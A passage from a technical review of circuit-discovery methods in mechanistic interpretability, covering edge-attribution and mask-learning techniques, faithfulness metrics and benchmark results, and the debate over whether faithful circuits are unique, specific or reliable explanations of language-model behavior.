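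EAP-IG uses integrated gradients instead of a single gradient. One version mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each mixture, usually with five mixtures. The other interpolates the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so its compute is multiplied by the number of layers as well as the number of interpolation steps.

Mask learning finds the edges by optimization. Each edge $e$ from $u$ gets a number $z_e$ between 0 and 1 and carries a blend of the two activations, $z_e a_u + (1 - z_e)a'_u$. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize

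$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{masked model}) + \lambda\sum_e z_e$$

The first term preserves the behavior and the second penalizes every edge kept. After training, the researcher rounds each $z_e$ to 0 or 1. Edge pruning works this way. It can account for interactions between edges because it changes many of them together, but the penalty still favors dropping one of two interchangeable heads. Matryoshka attribution also learns a mask, but without this penalty.

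All of these methods start again for each new behavior. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train one policy to prune edges for twelve behaviors in GPT-2 small, then applied it unchanged to seven others. The policy kept 628 edges for choosing a gendered pronoun, and the resulting circuit matched the full model almost exactly. It kept 1,175 edges for a simple syllogism, and that circuit matched less well. Brief extra training cut the syllogism circuit to 290 edges and improved the match. Searching separately for each behavior still gives smaller circuits with less computation.

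### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside the circuit is ablated. On the sentences Wang and colleagues used, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit alone came within 0.46 of this, achieving 87% of the full model's performance.

However, a reduced version with 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and the three loosely fitting heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. By this measure the smaller circuit is better, even though it lacks heads that the model falls back on. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group at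 a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

A percentage of the full model's logit difference also has no proper zero point, since a model with every component patched to its counterfactual value usually prefers the wrong answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, uses that fully patched model as the baseline:

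$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything patched. If the circuit scores 2.6, the empty circuit −1.0 and the full model 3.0, then the circuit's faithfulness is $f = (2.6 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.9$.

$f$ can exceed 1 because some components, such as the negative name movers, lower the logit for the correct answer, "Mary". If a circuit leaves them out, their outputs come from the counterfactual run, where they lower the logit for "John" instead. If this raised the circuit's logit difference to 5.0, $f$ would be 1.5. That is a good result if the goal is to find the components that promote the right answer, but a bad one if the goal is to explain what the model does.

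Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores that summarize $f$ over circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. A method whose circuits have $f = 0.5$ over half the range and 1.5 over the other half gets a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5.

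### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tested only on tasks it can do. These are CMD scores for some of the combinations, with counterfactual patching throughout:

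| Model and task | Random edges | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Challenge | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The edge methods do very well on the two most-studied tasks and worse on science questions. Methods that select whole nodes scored 0.67 to 0.69 on ARC Challenge, close to random, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

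The random scores show how the CMD weights circuit size. If a circuit recovers nothing until it has half the edges, and $f$ then rises in a straight line to 1, the CMD is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges carry half of the weight, and those with fewer than 1% of the edges carry only 1% of it. A method could recover nothing with 1% of the edges, about 320 in GPT-2 small, and still get a CMD below 0.03, yet the circuit that ACDC found has only 68 edges. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a small circuit.

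The choice of ablation also affects measured faithfulness. Computing EAP scores with average activations instead of counterfactual ones raised the CMD on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the evaluation uses counterfactual patching. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation used in the evaluation can reverse the ranking of methods.

To test the methods against a known answer, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. The gradient methods for edges scored 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Their ranking differed from their ranking on faithfulness. EAP with average activations scored 0.78, ahead of the counterfactual version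 at 0.73, and the inputs version of EAP-IG, the best method overall on CPR and CMD, scored lowest of the group at 0.71. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28, perhaps because its compute demands limited it to fewer examples, or because it tests each edge alone. This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that a method can find faithful circuits without being the best at finding the true one.

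*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this ensemble raised CPR from 1.85, the score for EAP-IG with inputs, to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

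Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of the training data and negative on others. They filtered out these unstable edges, controlled the share of positive edges, and replaced the greedy selection with an exact optimization. The combination lowered CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 on GPT-2 small and made similarly small differences on most other tasks. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B it did much worse, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP. Most of the gains, which Arad and colleagues describe as notable, were on tasks where CMD was already close to zero. Their results include no entry from any team for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC, where there was the most room to improve.

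The two scores also come from different circuits. For any one series of circuits, CMD must be at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. A method can therefore have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 only if it selects different edges for each score, presumably the most positive ones for CPR and the largest in absolute value for CMD.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark, so the CMD of the circuits behind that score must average at least 4.6, far worse than random. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the overshoot directly on the circuits of whole components that Arora and colleagues had released, and found an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. But when they capped $f$ at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, Matryoshka attribution scored higher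 on faithfulness than JuntaLearner, so overshoot doesn't explain all of its lead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, among gradient methods, relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1-8B tasks and the second best on the other two.

JuntaLearner looks for heads that the behavior needs rather than heads that can reproduce it. It patches sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, and learns which sets damage the behavior most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score the result by how much of the behavior disappears when they patch only the circuit. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, with small circuits weighted more heavily, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one fixed setting per model, compared with 0.64 for patching each head separately and 0.55 for Matryoshka attribution. Its advantage over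 separate patching is mainly speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for separate patching.

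## Does a faithful circuit show how the model performs the task?

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behavior under one kind of ablation. The full model might still produce the behavior in another way, and a different circuit might score just as well.

### The score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit by replacing the heads outside the circuit with their mean values and keeping each head in the circuit only at the token positions where it had a role. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices, some of which moved the score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while using values from other prompts instead of means lowered it. Scores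 also varied widely between prompts, so the average partly reflects overshooting on some prompts and failure on others.

Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two tiny purpose-built transformers only with zero ablation. One of these models computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The only useful information carried by one of its edges is each character's position, which is the same for every input. Patching in a value from another input preserves that information, so the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases it, which makes the output fail. Miller and colleagues found that ACDC's results perfectly matched the circuit that counterfactual patching requires.

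The correct circuit therefore depends on the researcher's choice of ablation as well as the set of prompts. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that expectation for granted. Some of the variation in scores is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims.

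*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three stricter tests. First, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Second, after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. Third, every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge from a randomly added path. Two circuits hard-coded into tiny transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained models did, and the indirect-object circuit failed every test. However, a circuit that does 1% worse than the model on every prompt would fail the first test, so a circuit that fails may still be useful. Shi and colleagues found that the four discovered circuits were still far from random subnetworks.

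Many researchers test circuits with a shortcut that overstates how well the circuits perform. They keep every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, even edges that the search removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with keeping only the selected edges, using a word-copying task and a core of edges shared by circuits from five sets of prompts. Keeping the extra edges raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to 97%. The inflation must be much smaller for the complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B, which reached 88% with only their selected edges.

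Even a strict test samples only some inputs and some ablation values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. Let $f_G$ be the full model and $f_C$ the circuit with everything else fixed. Their algorithm searches for a circuit that satisfies

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

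where $x$ is a test input. They join a copy of the circuit to the model so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the outputs. A second guarantee holds the input fixed and covers every value that the ablated components could take over a range of inputs. In their experiments, tiny perturbations broke the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. All of these experiments used vision models, where a small change in pixel values has an obvious meaning. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a text prompt.

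### Many circuits can fit one behavior

Proving that a circuit is faithful doesn't prove that it is the only faithful one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. The output is the XOR ($\oplus$) of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
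| $v_6$ | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ copies $x_2$, while the circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, which is also $x_2$. Both circuits are correct for every possible input, and each needs all of its nodes, yet they share no nodes and suggest different algorithms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, 85 different circuits had perfect accuracy. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, meaning ways to label their neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number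 of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alternatives. Larger models that use their capacity more fully might therefore have fewer too, but Méloux and colleagues argue that this needs evidence.

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. In their copying task, the prompt lists five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, and the model must produce the target. They ran ACDC three times on each of four bands of word frequency and on a mixture, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same frequency band shared only about 39% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different bands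 shared about 37%. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were also larger. These differences alone do not show that the models have a separate mechanism for rare words.

Tests of function contradict that conclusion. Edges selected for only one set of prompts kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the other sets. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges selected for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping the internal state at the final token between frequency bands also worked as reliably as swapping it within a band. However, the complete circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the lower score to the smaller size of the circuits for more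 common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, edges again transferred well, but the imbalance between complete circuits reversed in four of the five models.

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. In all six, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms in small models, but they could still miss a subtler division inside a large pretrained model.

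The result casts more doubt on lists of edges than on explanations of a mechanism. The edges common to all conditions disproportionately involved previous-token and induction heads, which earlier researchers had identified as the basis of copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

Sometimes a model's mechanism changes while its behavior stays the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. The model learned to choose between "is" and "are" within the first 2% of training. Early on, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the position of the verb, but a third head later took over, a change that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

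### Circuits that several tasks have in common

A circuit might be faithful and stable because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG scores, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit, so the circuits were consistent.

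But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing an entire MLP block is likely to damage performance on most tasks. Li and Subramani set components to zero in their main tests, but mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

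The pattern reversed for circuits built from individual MLP neurons. The gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching, but the median reuse across prompts fell to 3.9% and 4.5%. The neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on accuracy, which is unsurprising if the model identifies indirect objects mainly with attention heads.

Consistency between circuits can also come from the method rather than the model. The component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (0 means nothing in common, 1 means identical), while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks.

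Specificity may be the wrong thing to expect, though. Li and Subramani suggest that models might reuse general-purpose machinery because this helps them generalize. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models reuse neurons more within a domain than across domains. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. Overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains.

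Han and colleagues then patched each task's neurons with values from an alternative prompt and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 on tasks in other domains. The contrast was strongest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had only the broad division between language and everything else. These results partly answer the objection about specificity, since related tasks should share some neurons. They don't address consistency, because the researchers ranked neurons for each task as a whole, and they don't show how the neurons work together.

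### The choice of prompts

Circuit searches usually average scores over a dataset, on the assumption that the model handles every prompt in it the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, broke this assumption on purpose. They mixed addition problems with entity binding, a task in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. These are the faithfulness scores for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B:

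| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts matched or outperformed the specialized circuits on both tasks, so its faithfulness did not show that it combined two mechanisms. The combination was visible in its edges, of which 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both.

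The same thing can happen within what a researcher considers one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred to the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A circuit that fails to transfer can't explain the whole task, although the mechanisms for the two variants may partly overlap.

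Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses subsamples of the dataset to build a circuit that provably stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This protects against a few unusual prompts, but not against a dataset that leaves out a kind of prompt the model handles differently.

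### Different units

If whole MLP blocks are too coarse and neurons too inconsistent, a better unit might be the feature, a pattern of activation that a second network learns to recognize. One such network, the sparse autoencoder, represents each activation with a few features from a large learned set. Another, the transcoder, also approximates the model's computation by replacing an MLP block with a simpler function built from features. In 2025, Anthropic's work on circuit tracing connected such features into attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to the output.

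The substitute does not compute in the same way as the original. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that this makes it hard to relate features back to the model's weights or to predict what will happen on a different kind of input. Features also haven't solved the problem that Li and Subramani found. When they repeated their tests with autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

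Neurons have the advantage of already being part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head in the final version of Pythia-1B carry most of the information about whether a subject is singular or plural. The circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow behavior with two possible answers, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that many tasks don't rely on such a stable set of neurons.

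Braun and colleagues divide up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

A second network assigns each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. Training pushes these values down, so that few pieces count as necessary. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between $g_c$ and 1. Checking every combination of multipliers is impossible, so the algorithm tests random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

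This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. In the XOR network above, $\{v_1\}$ would fail, because restoring $v_2$ without $v_3$ makes the output wrong. The only minimal set that passes is $v_1$ to $v_5$, which is every node that does anything. The rule still leaves some ambiguity, because if either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, either one alone would pass.

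Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found interpretable pieces, including some that span several attention heads, and the method balanced accuracy against the number of active pieces better than transcoders did under standard training. The model is roughly half the size of GPT-2 small, so the method's performance on large models is still unknown.

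Researchers can also train a model that is easier to analyze. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. However, a circuit found in such a model may not show how a conventionally trained model performs the same task.

### Larger models and longer behaviors

Model size is no longer the main obstacle to scoring components. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in models with up to 123 billion parameters. Careful circuit searches are much slower. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to find 75 copying circuits in models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

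The behaviors studied are still short. All 46 of Han and colleagues' tasks require predicting the next token, and each prompt has a matched alternative that reverses the answer. A model that writes a program or works through a long plan produces thousands of tokens, and many different outputs may be acceptable. Such tasks often have no obvious matched prompt and no single logit difference that measures success. Han and colleagues also read some of the longer text that models produced after ablation. Removing language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly preserved the reasoning, while removing physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These results link broad sets of neurons to features of open-ended text, but they don't explain how the models produced that text.

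Faster scoring doesn't replace the human work of interpretation. Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, but they examined only the three attention heads and left the 14 MLP blocks for later research. Researchers can test an interpretation by using it to change the model and seeing whether the result matches their prediction. Braun and colleagues rewrote the weights that their small model used to predict emoticons, and its behavior changed as they expected.
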